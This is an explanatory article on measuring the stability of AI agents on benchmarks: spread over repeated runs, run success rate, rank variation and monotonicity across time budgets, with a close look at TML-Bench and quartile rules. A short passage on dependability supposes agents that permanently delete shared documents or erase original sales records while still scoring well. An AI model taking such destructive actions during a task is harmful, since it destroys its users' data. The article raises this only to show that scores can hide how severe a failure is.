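# Stability metrics for AI agent benchmarks: relative interquartile range, run success rate, rank variation and monotonicity across budgets

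## Why one score does not describe an agent

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as running code, opening files or calling other programs, and use the results to choose its next step. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and usually publish one number per agent. That number doesn't show that the same agent can get different scores on two attempts at the same task, fail to deliver anything, do well on one task and badly on another, or do worse when it has more time.

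Stability metrics describe this behaviour. Four are common: the spread of an agent's scores over repeated attempts, the share of attempts that end in a valid result, the variation in the agent's rank from task to task, and the share of cases in which more time does not lower the agent's score. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) reported all four for ten models on data-science tasks.

A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from a clean start. A *budget* is the limit on the time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) that the agent may use in a run. A *setting* is one combination of agent, task and budget, and researchers usually run each setting several times. The *harness* is the software that gives the agent its task and tools, enforces the limits and scores the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers,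 distinguishes an agent harness, which enables the model to act, from an evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks and grades them. It also notes that a test of "an agent" is a test of the model and harness together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) likewise defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. The same model in a different harness is therefore a different agent for the purposes of measurement.

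### Two invented agents

In a made-up example, two agents, A and B, each predict house prices and, as a separate task, the daily number of visitors to a shop. The harness scores a run by its prediction error, the average distance between the agent's predictions and the true values, so lower is better. Errors are in thousands of dollars for the houses and visitors per day for the shop. On each task, each agent makes five runs with a 10-minute budget and five with a 20-minute budget. That gives eight combinations of agent, task and budget, and 40 runs in total.

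| Task | Budget | Agent | Errors in five runs, best first | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 10 min | A | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 20 |
| House prices | 10 min | B | 12, 15, 20, 30, 48 | 20 |
| House prices | 20 min | A | 17, 18, 19, 19, 20 | 19 |
| House prices | 20 min | B | 11, 13, 16, 27, no result | 14.5 |
| Shop visitors | 10 min | A | 38, 39, 40, 42, 43 | 40 |
| Shop visitors | 10 min | B | 31, 36, 40, 55, 70 | 40 |
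| Shop visitors | 20 min | A | 36, 37, 38, 39, 41 | 38 |
| Shop visitors | 20 min | B | 30, 37, 46, 58, 81 | 46 |

The *median* is the middle score when the scores are put in order. (With an even number of scores, it is the average of the middle two, hence B's 14.5.) At 10 minutes, A and B have the same median on house prices and the same median on shop visitors, so a ranking by median would show a tie on both tasks. But a tester who ran each agent only once on house prices would probably see one agent win. Of the 25 ways to pair one of A's 10-minute runs with one of B's, A wins 12, B wins 12 and one is a tie. The margin could be as large as 30 in A's favour or 10 in B's, and the tester could not know that another attempt might reverse the result.

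We need a measure of spread to describe the difference between the agents. The *p*th *percentile* of a set of scores is the value with *p* percent of the scores below it, so the median is the 50th percentile. The *interquartile range*, or IQR, is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, called the quartiles, and is roughly the width of the middle half of the scores. With five scores, there is usually no value with exactly a quarter of them below it, so software uses a rule to estimate the quartiles. *PERCENTILE*, a manual page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three such rules. The one labelled R7, the default in Excel and the statistics language R, takes the second and fourth of five ordered scores as the quartiles. For house prices at 10 minutes, A's IQR is therefore 21 − 19 = 2, and B's is 30 − 15 = 15.

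The choice of quartile rule can change the IQR considerably when there are few runs. According to NIST, the three rules give fairly similar results and any of them will do for most purposes, but they can differ in small samples, and five runs is a very small sample. The rule labelled R6 puts the quartiles halfway between the first and second scores and halfway between the fourth and fifth. B's IQR is then 39 − 13.5 = 25.5, which is 70% larger than before from the same scores, and A's is 3. An "IQR over five runs" may therefore not be the same quantity in two different benchmarks. The figures that follow use R7.

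The *standard deviation* measures spread around the mean, and every score counts towards it. One takes each score's distance from the mean, squares it, adds up the squares, divides by one less than the number of scores, and takes the square root:

s = √( Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (N − 1) )

B's five house-price errors at 10 minutes have a mean of 25 and differ from it by −13, −10, −5, 5 and 23. The squares of these differences add up to 848. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 212, so the standard deviation is about 14.6, compared with about 1.6 for A.

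Here the same agent is more erratic by both the IQR and the standard deviation, but the two measures respond quite differently to an extreme error. If B's worst error rises from 48 to 480, the median stays at 20 and the IQR at 15, while the standard deviation jumps to about 206. NIST's *Measures of Scale* recommends the IQR, among other measures, for data with long tails because a few extreme values can distort the standard deviation. That is good advice for someone who wants to know how a typical run behaves, but someone who has to deal with the consequences of the 480 needs a measure that reflects it.

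An agent's *rank* is its position when the agents are ordered from best to worst on a task. With 20 minutes for the house prices task, B ranks first because its median of 14.5 is better than A's 19.

### Four things "stable" can mean

Calling an agent stable can mean that its runs finish, that the finished runs get similar scores, that it keeps its rank across tasks, or that it does better with a bigger budget. An agent can do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

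All 20 of A's runs produced a usable set of predictions, compared with 19 of B's 20, a *run success rate* of 95%. B's failed run has no error to enter in the table. Leaving it out gives B a median of 14.5 in the setting where the run failed, which is the best house-price figure in the table. Treating the missing error as infinite raises that median to 16, whereas a mean would itself become infinite. Most readers of a league table will never learn which convention was used.

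The spread of an agent's scores is separate from how often its runs finish. All ten of B's runs on shop visitors finished, but their errors ranged from 30 to 81. Another agent could crash half the time and score almost identically in the runs it finished. A measure of spread that covers only finished runs would make that agent look stable.

B ranks first on house prices at 20 minutes and second on shop visitors, so A moves from second to first. A's own runs are tightly bunched on both tasks, and its rank changed only because B's results did. An agent's rank depends on the other agents in the comparison, so a shifting rank is weak evidence that the agent itself is erratic.

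When the time budget doubles, A's median error falls from 20 to 19 on house prices and from 40 to 38 on shop visitors. B's median error falls on house prices but rises from 40 to 46 on shop visitors. B may be using the extra minutes to make a decent first attempt worse, but the rise could easily be luck, because each median comes from only five runs and B's 10-minute errors on that task already ranged from 31 to 70. A wide spread at one budget limits what we can conclude about how an agent responds to more time.

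### Graded scores and pass-or-fail scores

Prediction error is a graded score, so a slightly better run gets a slightly better number. Many agent benchmarks instead score each run as a pass or a fail. Anthropic gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, where the agent gets a reported problem in a real software project and scores 1 if its solution fixes the failing tests without breaking the others, and 0 otherwise.

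The IQR is of little use for pass/fail scores. Suppose a house-price run passes if its error is below 25. At 10 minutes, A passes all five runs and B passes three. B's ordered scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so its IQR is 1. If B had passed four, its IQR would have been 0, the same as for an agent that always passes or one that always fails. With five runs, the IQR can only be 0 or 1. The natural summary is the *task success rate*, the share of runs that solve the task. For a single task, it also determines the spread, because the standard deviation of a list of ones and zeros depends only on its average.

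Run success and task success are easily confused. A run that crashes and a run that returns a wrong answer both score 0 on a pass-or-fail benchmark, but only the crash lowers the run success rate. On a graded benchmark, a run can count as successful even with very poor predictions, as B's did with an error of 81.

Turning a graded score into a pass or a fail also discards information, and what is lost depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 25, A looks perfect and B looks unreliable. At a lower threshold of 16, A never passes, while B passes twice. B is therefore the better choice for a team that needs one excellent model and can make five attempts. The same caution applies to the weighted scoring Anthropic describes, in which the combined marks from several checks must reach a threshold.

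### Why identical runs differ

Most of the variation begins with how language models generate text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service agent whose next token will be one of four actions. It has a probability of about 64% of looking up the order, 20% of passing the case to a human, 14% of asking a question and 2% of refusing the request. More than a third of runs will therefore do something other than look up the order. In a chatbot, a different draw might change only a phrase, but the result of an agent's action is added to the model's input, so a different draw can lead to a different sequence of actions.

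A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of looking up the order to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token without a random draw.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that benchmark scores still varied between runs at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, a paper of November 2026, attributes such variation to rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. When software handles many requests in one batch, the order of addition depends partly on the shape of the batch, and a change in the last digit is enough to switch which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. The paper therefore treats the effect as numerical rather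 than random. It is still effectively random to someone running a benchmark on a shared service, because the batch depends on other users' requests at that moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports the problem both in commercial services and in open-source software on a user's own machines.

Results can also vary because web pages change, databases update and tools time out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, can make sampling repeatable under matched conditions but cannot stop a web page from changing. A benchmark can prevent some of this variation by giving each run a clean copy of the same files and no internet access, but not all of it, so repeated runs are necessary.

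### Consistency and dependability

*Consistency* means getting the same result each time, even if that result is bad. An agent that ignored the data and predicted the same price for every house would have an IQR of zero on every task, though its predictions would be useless.

*Dependability* is an older and more demanding idea from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". As a working test, a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. What is acceptable depends on the use. B's error of 48 may be tolerable if an estate agent checks each estimate, but ruinous if a company uses the estimates to make automatic offers. The paper lists several attributes of dependability, including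 reliability, meaning continuity of correct service, and safety, meaning the absence of catastrophic consequences.

Consistency helps justify trust in an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) compares two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always solves the same tasks and fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. Their average scores are the same, but a user can learn which tasks not to give the consistent one.

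Scores may not reflect the severity of an agent's failures at all. Rabanser and colleagues also imagine two file-management agents with 80% accuracy, one of which sometimes misnames a folder while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. Similarly, A could reach a house-price error of 20 in every run but erase the original sales records in one of them, and its median, IQR and rank would not change. Testing may also miss such a failure if it is rare. An agent that erases records in one run out of a hundred has about an 82% chance of completing 20 runs without doing so.

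## TML-Bench: ten models, four competitions and three time limits

TML-Bench, the benchmark that reported all four stability statistics together, tests how well an agent can predict one column of a data table. Its tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Pinchuk tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including MiniMax-M2.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and models from the DeepSeek and GLM families. Each model worked on four competitions under limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, giving 12 settings per model and 120 in all.

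| Competition | What the agent predicts | Measure | Training rows | Test rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | Whether a customer leaves | AUC | 12,000 | 3,000 | 12 |
| Foot traffic | Foot traffic at shops in Würzburg | RMSE | 41,155 | 10,289 | 4 |
| Road accidents | Accident risk | RMSE | 414,203 | 103,551 | 12 |
| Exams | Exam score | RMSE | 504,000 | 126,000 | 11 |

A feature is a column the agent can use to make its prediction. In each competition, a fifth of the rows are test rows, and the agent never sees their answers.

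The bank task uses the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen customer who left gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen customer who stayed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The other three tasks use the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared prediction error. Lower is better, and the RMSE is in the same units as the quantity the agent predicts. An RMSE in exam points can't sensibly be averaged with an AUC, so an overall ranking across the four competitions needs a common scale.

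### One run from start to score

A run begins in a clean workspace that holds only the files meant for the agent. One file contains the training rows with their answers, and another contains the test rows without answers. The model works through Kilo Code, a coding agent available as an extension for the code editor VS Code. The model reads the files, writes and runs a program that learns from the training rows, looks at the output and, if time remains, tries to improve on it. It has no internet access, so it can't look up a winning solution. Before the time runs out, it has to produce a submission, a file of predictions for the test rows.

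The time limit applies only to this stage. Afterwards the harness checks the file, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the hidden answers, which it keeps outside the workspace.

A run succeeds if it produces a valid submission and receives a score. Pinchuk recommends recording whether each failed run ended in a timeout, a validation error or a runtime error. A timeout means the agent ran out of time before submitting. A validation error means the harness can't accept the submitted file, as would happen if it lacked predictions for some of the 3,000 bank customers. A runtime error means the software failed while running.

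Some of these failures have causes outside the model. Model hosting services sometimes return errors, and runs that share a machine compete for memory, which matters most on the large tables. Pinchuk advises limiting simultaneous runs on heavy tasks, and pausing or skipping a model that keeps failing. Skipping saves money, but it also leaves runs that might have failed out of the success rate.

A limit in seconds also means that the same model could do better on a faster hosting service. A 240-second run has room for at most 24 replies if each takes 10 seconds, but only eight if each takes 30.

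### Which runs count

For each setting, Pinchuk reports the median of the earliest five successful runs, and compares only models with five successes in all 12 settings. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the bank task with one time limit, and the results in order are 0.90, a timeout, 0.93, 0.91, an invalid file, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.94. The earliest five successes are 0.90, 0.93, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.89, so the reported median is 0.91. Taking the earliest five is sensible, because a tester who could choose the best five would report 0.92. But the median leaves out failures, so a model that often fails can have the same median as one that never does.

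In the abstract, Pinchuk instead writes that each model is run five times per task and budget. The two descriptions agree only if no run failed. With exactly five attempts per setting, a model would need 60 successes out of 60 to qualify. A model whose runs succeed 95% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing that, and one at 99% would have a 55% chance. If all ten models had done it, their success rates would all be 100% and there would be little reason to report them. Pinchuk more likely kept running each setting until it had five successes. The published medians would then be based on 600 successful runs, which took at most 113 hours of agent time, out of a larger number of attempts.

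### From medians to a league table

Pinchuk puts the medians on a common scale by min-max normalisation, which gives the best model 1, the worst model 0 and the others a value in proportion. For one competition and one time limit, the formula is

normalised score = (s − s_worst) / (s_best − s_worst)

where s is the model's median, and s_best and s_worst are the best and worst medians among the models compared. The same formula works for AUC and RMSE. With RMSE the best median is the lowest, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both negative (or the top is zero) and the signs cancel.

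Each model's best score across the budgets then counts as its score for that competition, and its overall score is the average over the four competitions. The table below shows an example for the foot-traffic task with three invented models, P, Q and R. Each cell gives the median RMSE, followed by the normalised score.

| Model | 240 s | 600 s | 1,200 s | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 → 1.0 | 66 → 0.2 | 64 → 0.4 | 1.0 |
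| Q | 70 → 0.5 | 50 → 1.0 | 52 → 1.0 | 1.0 |
| R | 80 → 0.0 | 70 → 0.0 | 72 → 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 600 seconds, for example, the best error is 50 and the worst is 70, so P gets (66 − 70) / (50 − 70) = 0.2. If P scores 0.98, 0.60 and 0.70 on the other competitions, its overall score is (1.0 + 0.98 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.82.

P and Q tie at 1.0 although Q's lowest error is 50 and P's is 60. P scored 1.0 because it led at 240 seconds, when all three models were doing badly, and it did not match that error at the longer limits. With three time limits, three models can share the top score on one competition without any two of them having equal errors. The rule also favours erratic models. A model with normalised scores of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3 beats one that scores 0.9 at every limit, and because each median comes from only five runs, a lucky result at one limit may be enough to put a model ahead.

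The other problem is that the normalized scores depend on the worst result. On the bank task, one model had an AUC of 0.813 while the leaders reached 0.928, and most of the 0.115 range between them contains no models. A model at 0.926 gets a normalized score of 0.98 and a model at 0.920 gets 0.93, so the bank task hardly separates them. If the weakest model were removed and 0.920 became the worst result, the same two models would get 0.75 and 0.

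This can reverse the order of two models. Suppose the overall score is the average of the bank task and one other task, on which the model at 0.926 gets 0.60 and the model at 0.920 gets 0.80. With the poor model in the comparison, the averages are 0.79 and 0.87, so the model at 0.920 is ahead. If the poor model drops out and the scores on the other task stay the same, the averages become 0.68 and 0.40, and the model at 0.926 is ahead, although neither model's own results have changed. The rule that a model needs five successes in every setting can therefore affect the order of the remaining models as well as which models appear in the table.

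Fixed reference points avoid this. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, ran agents on ten Kaggle competitions and used a gold-normalised score:

gold-normalised score = 100 × (s − s_nothing) / (s_gold − s_nothing)

Here s_nothing is the score of a do-nothing submission and s_gold is the threshold for a gold medal on the competition's leaderboard. An agent's score no longer depends on which other agents take part, but strong agents can still get similar scores. With a do-nothing AUC of 0.5 and an assumed gold threshold of 0.93, models at 0.920 and 0.926 would get 97.7 and 99.1. The model at 0.813 would get 73, which seems fairer than 0 because its predictions are far better than guessing.

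Another option is to count medals, as MLE-bench does. This larger benchmark compares each submission with the human leaderboard of a past Kaggle competition. Medals also distort results, as the experiments in *MLE-World* (2026) show. In one competition, 150 human teams share a perfect AUC of 1, so a submission with 0.99996 wins no medal. Across 17 tasks, the Pairwise method won gold 9.8 percentage points more often than the Fusion method, but Fusion's average leaderboard position was 4.4 percentile points better. Each task had three runs, so Pairwise's lead amounts to five gold medals across 51 runs.

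### What the ten models achieved

MiniMax-M2.1 had the best aggregate score over the four competitions. That score depends on the choice of scale and on using each model's best time limit, so it is weaker evidence than a lead on every task at every time limit would be.

Average performance improved as the time limit grew. Min-max scores computed separately for each limit can't show such an improvement, because they would all stay the same if every model halved its error. The comparison requires raw scores or one scale for all three limits. Individual models improved less consistently. Only 23 of the 40 model-competition pairs never got worse with more time, and Pinchuk describes the effect of time on some models as noisy at the current number of runs.

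These results come from models working through Kilo Code. Pinchuk gave every model the same harness to make the comparison fair, and chose one that works with many models to reduce the risk that a model fails because it doesn't fit the software. Pinchuk warns that other harnesses may give different scores or failure rates.

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to take the warning seriously. It tested models on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions, in both its own harness and general coding harnesses. MiniMax M3, a later model from the family that led TML-Bench, won a medal in 68.2% of cases in the paper's harness and 54.5% in OpenAI's Codex. Two smaller models changed places. Nex-N2.5-mini led Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B by 47.0% to 39.4% in the paper's harness but trailed it by 36.4% to 47.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The percentages fit three runs on each of the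 22 tasks, which would make the gaps five and seven runs out of 66. Luck may explain part of the reversal, but a difference in harness can clearly matter as much as a modest difference between models.

The ten models date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. In the simplest harness that Tam and colleagues compared, gpt-oss-120b had a gold-normalised score of 70.5 and the newer gpt-6-sol had 93.2. Those scores come from the best of 100 attempts per competition, with the agent learning its score after each attempt, so they are more generous than scores from a single TML-Bench run. Current tests also tend to be longer. Du and colleagues allowed 12 hours and a powerful graphics processor for each task, while Pinchuk allowed at most 20 minutes. TML-Bench's figures are therefore useful for studying how the statistics behave, but they are a poor guide to what agents can do in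 late 2026.

### The four stability statistics

Pinchuk's four statistics show much of what the league table leaves out, including how a model did at the two budgets other than its best.

| Statistic | Question | What changes between the results compared |
|---|---|---|
| Relative interquartile range | Do repeated runs get similar scores? | Only the run |
| Run success rate | How often does a run end in a valid, scored submission? | Only the run |
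| Rank standard deviation | Does the model keep its place among the ten? | The competition |
| Monotonicity rate | Does the model do at least as well with more time? | The time limit |

The relative interquartile range is the IQR divided by the absolute value of the median. This removes the units, so a spread in exam points can be compared with a spread in foot traffic. The rank standard deviation needs no such division because ranks have no units. The monotonicity rate is the share of curves in which the result never gets worse as the time limit increases. Each curve joins one model's results on one competition at 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. In the invented table above, P fails because its error rises from 60 to 66, and Q fails because its error rises from 50 to 52.

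A metric's name does not fully specify its calculation. The IQR depends on the quartile rule, as the scores of invented agent B showed. A run success rate depends on which attempts are counted: all of them, only those up to the fifth success, or all except those that failed because the hosting service was down. In the bank task example, counting all eight attempts gives a success rate of 75% (six out of eight), while stopping at the fifth success gives 71% (five out of seven).

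Computing ranks requires choosing a score and a way to handle ties. On foot traffic, P and Q tie for first when ranked by the score kept from their best budgets, and a tester might give both rank 1 or rank 1.5. Ranking by lowest raw error puts Q first and P second, while ranking at 240 seconds puts P first. A monotonicity rate also requires a rule for very small changes. Under a strict rule, a rise in error from 50.00 to 50.01 breaks monotonicity just as a rise from 50 to 80 does. Pinchuk has published the benchmark's code and materials, and anyone comparing another agent with TML-Bench's figures should take these choices from the code, since a different convention could easily produce a difference unrelated to the agents.

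## Relative interquartile range, computed from TML-Bench's figures

Pinchuk plots the relative IQR without giving a formula, but the term normally means

relative IQR = (Q3 − Q1) / |median|

where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the scores in one setting. The absolute value keeps the result positive when the median is negative. For the invented agents on house prices at 10 minutes, the relative IQR is 2/20 = 0.10 for A and 15/20 = 0.75 for B.

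Statisticians use several other ratios for the same purpose. Arachchige, Prendergast and Staudte (2019), in *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation*, multiply the IQR over the median by 0.75. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), whose IQR is about 1.35 times its standard deviation, this brings the result close to the standard deviation divided by the mean. They also mention a measure from 1929, (Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1), which is half the relative IQR when the median lies midway between the quartiles. B's figure would be 0.56 with the 0.75 factor and 0.33 on the 1929 measure, so "relative" spreads from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

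### Four settings from TML-Bench

Pinchuk's published figures give these values for four of the 120 settings:

| Model | Task | Budget | Relative IQR | Upper quartile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 Flash | Foot traffic | 1,200 s | 1.41 | 1.41 to 2.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Foot traffic | 600 s | 1.44 | 1.44 to 2.44 |
| TNG-R1T2-Chimera | Exam scores | 600 s | 0.43 | 1 to 1.43 |
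| Nemotron-3-Nano | Exam scores | 240 s | 0.17 | 1 to 1.17 |

An RMSE can't be negative, so the lower quartile must lie between zero and the median. The upper quartile is the lower quartile plus the IQR, which gives the last column. For GLM 4.7 Flash, the upper quartile is therefore at least 41% above the median error and may be more than twice the median.

The exam-score values are lower but still matter. If two models both had a relative IQR of 0.17 and their median errors differed by 5%, one run of each would not reliably show which was better. The two highest values are both for foot traffic, with different models and budgets. The task itself may make agents erratic, but four settings out of 120 are too few to establish that.

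### Which runs the quartiles use

With five scores, the quartile rule determines whether the best and worst runs count at all. NumPy, the main numerical library for the programming language Python, gives a general formula for where a quartile falls among the ordered scores:

position = p × (n + 1 − α − β) + α

Here n is the number of scores, p is 0.25 for Q1 and 0.75 for Q3, and α and β are constants that depend on the rule. Both constants are 1 under R7, which puts the quartiles of five scores at positions 2 and 4, and 0 under R6, which puts them at positions 1.5 and 4.5. Position 1.5 is halfway between the lowest and second-lowest scores.

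Suppose five runs on the exam task have errors of 8.70, 8.71, 8.72, 8.74 and 20. R7 gives an IQR of 8.74 − 8.71 = 0.03 and a relative IQR of 0.003. R6 gives a lower quartile of 8.705 and an upper quartile of 14.37, halfway between 8.74 and 20. The relative IQR is then 0.65, almost 190 times the R7 figure for the same scores.

A programmer could easily switch between these rules without noticing. NumPy uses R7 by default, under the name "linear", while Python's own quantiles function uses R6 by default, under the name "exclusive". *Sample quantiles* (2017), an article from the statistics software company SAS, compares nine common rules and finds that they differ most in small data sets with a large gap between neighbouring values. Four good runs and one terrible one fit that description. SAS's own software defaults to another rule, R2, which picks the same two scores as R7 when there are five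 scores but not when there are eight.

The case for R6 is that five runs are only a sample. Python's documentation recommends R6, which it calls the "exclusive" method, when the population may contain more extreme values than the sample does, and a sixth run could be worse than the first five. R7 treats the lowest and highest scores as the 0th and 100th percentiles, as if no run could fall outside them, which makes the IQR too small on average. For five scores from a normal distribution, the average IQR is about 27% below the true value with R7 and about 23% above it with R6.

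R8, a compromise rule, has constants of one third and is only about 6% too high on the same test. According to the R Project's documentation, the statisticians Hyndman and Fan recommended R8 and others have argued for R6, although R itself uses R7. With the exam errors, the upper quartile under R8 is a third of the way from 8.74 to 20, so the relative IQR is 0.43.

R7 is therefore the least accurate of the three for five normal scores, but it is the only one whose IQR doesn't depend on how extreme a single outlier is. People usually choose the IQR for that property. A benchmark that uses R6 or R8 on five runs loses it, and its relative IQR may mostly reflect the worst run.

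In TML-Bench, what we can infer from GLM 4.7 Flash's relative IQR of 1.41 on its five foot-traffic runs depends on the quartile rule. Under R7, at least two runs had errors 41% or more above the median. Under R6, one run with an error nearly four times the median could produce the same figure even if the other four were almost equal.

### How many runs have to go wrong

The next table varies the number of bad runs. A good run on the exam task has an error between 8.70 and 8.74, and a bad one has an error of 20. The last column gives the chance of each number of bad runs if each run independently has a 10% chance of being bad.

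| Bad runs out of five | Relative IQR, R7 | Relative IQR, R6 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.65 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.05% |

The chance of at most one bad run is 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 92%. In all those cases the R7 figure stays at or below 0.003. Across 12 settings, an agent like this would produce about six bad runs, but there is a 36% chance that no setting would have more than one. All its relative IQRs would then look excellent.

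More runs don't solve this problem. With 20 runs per setting, at least five must be bad before the R7 upper quartile moves far. An agent that averages one bad run in ten has about a 96% chance of having fewer than five, so the IQR usually won't reflect a fault that affects a tenth of the scores. Crashed runs don't enter the calculation at all. Earlier work in reinforcement learning used the IQR for a similar purpose and paired it with CVaR, the average of the worst runs.

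The table also shows that the relative IQR can fall as an agent gets worse. It peaks at two bad runs, drops when a third makes the median bad, and under R7 reaches zero at four. A reader who looks only for low values would therefore prefer an agent with four bad runs out of five to one with two, so the relative IQR should be reported with the median.

### The effect of the scale

Dividing the IQR by the median removes the units, but the ratio still depends on where the scale's zero is, because adding a constant to every score changes the median but not the IQR.

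The bank task is scored by AUC, and an agent's relative IQR there depends on whether we use the AUC itself or its shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Suppose an agent has a median AUC of 0.92 and an IQR of 0.01. Its relative IQR is 0.01 / 0.92, or 1.1%. We could equally well describe the same runs by their shortfall, which has a median of 0.08 and the same IQR of 0.01. The relative IQR is then 12.5%, which makes the agent look more than eleven times as erratic.

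Relative IQR can hardly be large when the metric is AUC. On the bank task, the ten models' median AUCs ranged from 0.813 to 0.928. Even an agent with those two values as its quartiles and a median of 0.92 would have a relative IQR of only 0.125, which is below Nemotron-3-Nano's 0.17 on exam scores.

The relative IQR also depends on which error measure a benchmark uses. If an agent's RMSE has quartiles of 9 and 11 and a median of 10, its relative IQR is 0.20. Some benchmarks report the mean squared error instead, without taking the square root. For the same runs, the quartiles are then 81 and 121, the median is 100, and the relative IQR is 0.40.

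A median near zero is a worse problem, because it can make the ratio enormous. Scales that measure improvement can easily produce such medians. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to tune the training settings of 30 machine-learning programs. On its scale, 0 means the final result is no better than a baseline, and 1 means it matches a reference result, usually from a paper. Several models averaged close to 0, including Gemma2-2B at −0.001. Suppose an agent's five scores on one such task were −0.02, −0.01, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02. The IQR would be 0.02 and the relative IQR would be 20. Adding 0.009 to every score would cut the relative IQR to 2.

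The relative IQR is undefined when the median is zero. One of the tasks that Huai and colleagues used has as its raw score the win rate over 25 games of the puzzle 2048, and the baseline wins none. An agent that won no games in three of five runs would have a median of zero, and therefore no relative IQR, however well it played in the other two.

Huai and colleagues' own scores can have small denominators because they divide the agent's improvement by the gap between the baseline and the reference. On one task the baseline AUC is 0.928 and the reference is 0.930, so an agent that finished at 0.918 would score about −5, which could outweigh its results on several other tasks. They therefore limit every score to between −1 and 1. This keeps one task from dominating the average, but it can hide variation between runs. If all of an agent's runs on a task score −1 after the limit, their IQR is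 zero even if some were far worse than others.

These differences in scale also make relative IQRs hard to average across tasks. Tasks with naturally large values dominate the average, even though the figures have no units. Suppose agent X has a relative IQR of 1.40 on foot traffic and 0.01 on the bank task, while agent Y has 1.30 and 0.10. The averages are 0.705 for X and 0.70 for Y, which makes Y look slightly more stable, although its AUC on the bank task varies about ten times as much as X's and its foot-traffic errors vary only 7% less.

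Comparing agents one task at a time avoids this. For a single figure across tasks, it is better to divide the IQR by a fixed distance than by the agent's own median. One option is the distance between the endpoints of Tam and colleagues' gold-normalised scale. With the endpoints assumed earlier for the bank task, 0.5 and 0.93, an IQR of 0.01 is 2.3% of that distance, whether the scores are AUCs or shortfalls. This method also works when an agent's median is near zero, though the result still depends on the choice of endpoints.

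### Other measures on the same five runs

The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, is the median distance of the scores from their median, and dividing it by that median makes it relative. The *range* is the difference between the best and worst scores. The table below compares these measures with the relative IQR under R7. The first column of results uses the five exam errors from before, the second raises the worst error from 20 to 200, and the third has two runs with an error of 20 and three good runs.

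| Measure | One run at 20 | One run at 200 | Two runs at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQR / median | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.29 |
| MAD / median | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.46 | 1.82 | 0.47 |
| Range / median | 1.30 | 21.9 | 1.30 |

The MAD is the least sensitive of the four. It stays at 0.02 exam points with two bad runs out of five, because the other three scores are still within 0.02 of the median. It suits a tester who believes the odd results come from something irrelevant, such as an overloaded machine, and wants to know how much the remaining runs vary. It is a bad choice for anyone who thinks the agent caused the odd results.

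The coefficient of variation uses every score, but an extreme error raises the mean as well as the standard deviation, which limits the ratio. With five positive scores it cannot exceed √5, or about 2.24, and an error of 2,000 would bring it to only 2.19. It also barely distinguishes one run at 20 from two runs at 20. It works best when scores are spread fairly evenly around their mean, where it is more precise for a given number of runs.

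The range is the simplest of the four measures and the most useful for someone who worries about the worst result. However, it tends to grow with the number of runs, because a new run can widen it but never narrow it. For normally distributed scores, the average range is about 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 3.1 with ten. Ranges are therefore comparable only between settings with the same number of runs.

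The IQR fits well with Pinchuk's use of medians, because both describe the typical run. Prediction errors have a lower limit but no upper one, so an agent's scores are likely to have a long tail. For data with this kind of tail, NIST recommends the IQR and other robust measures, which a few extreme scores can't change much. Arachchige and colleagues say that the mean and standard deviation have no natural interpretation when scores are skewed. But an agent's extreme scores are part of its behaviour, whereas in many other uses of robust statistics an outlier is a faulty measurement that the analyst would discard.

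### How uncertain an IQR from five runs is

Five runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's spread. Arachchige and colleagues derived large-sample formulas for the standard error of the IQR over the median and of the coefficient of variation, each as a fraction of the measure's true value. For nearly normal scores whose standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, the standard error is 1.17/√n for the IQR over the median and 0.71/√n for the coefficient of variation, where n is the number of runs. With n = 5, these are 52% and 32%. The formulas aren't meant for such small samples, but an exact calculation for five normal scores under R7 gives a similar figure for the IQR, a standard error of about 57% of its average value.

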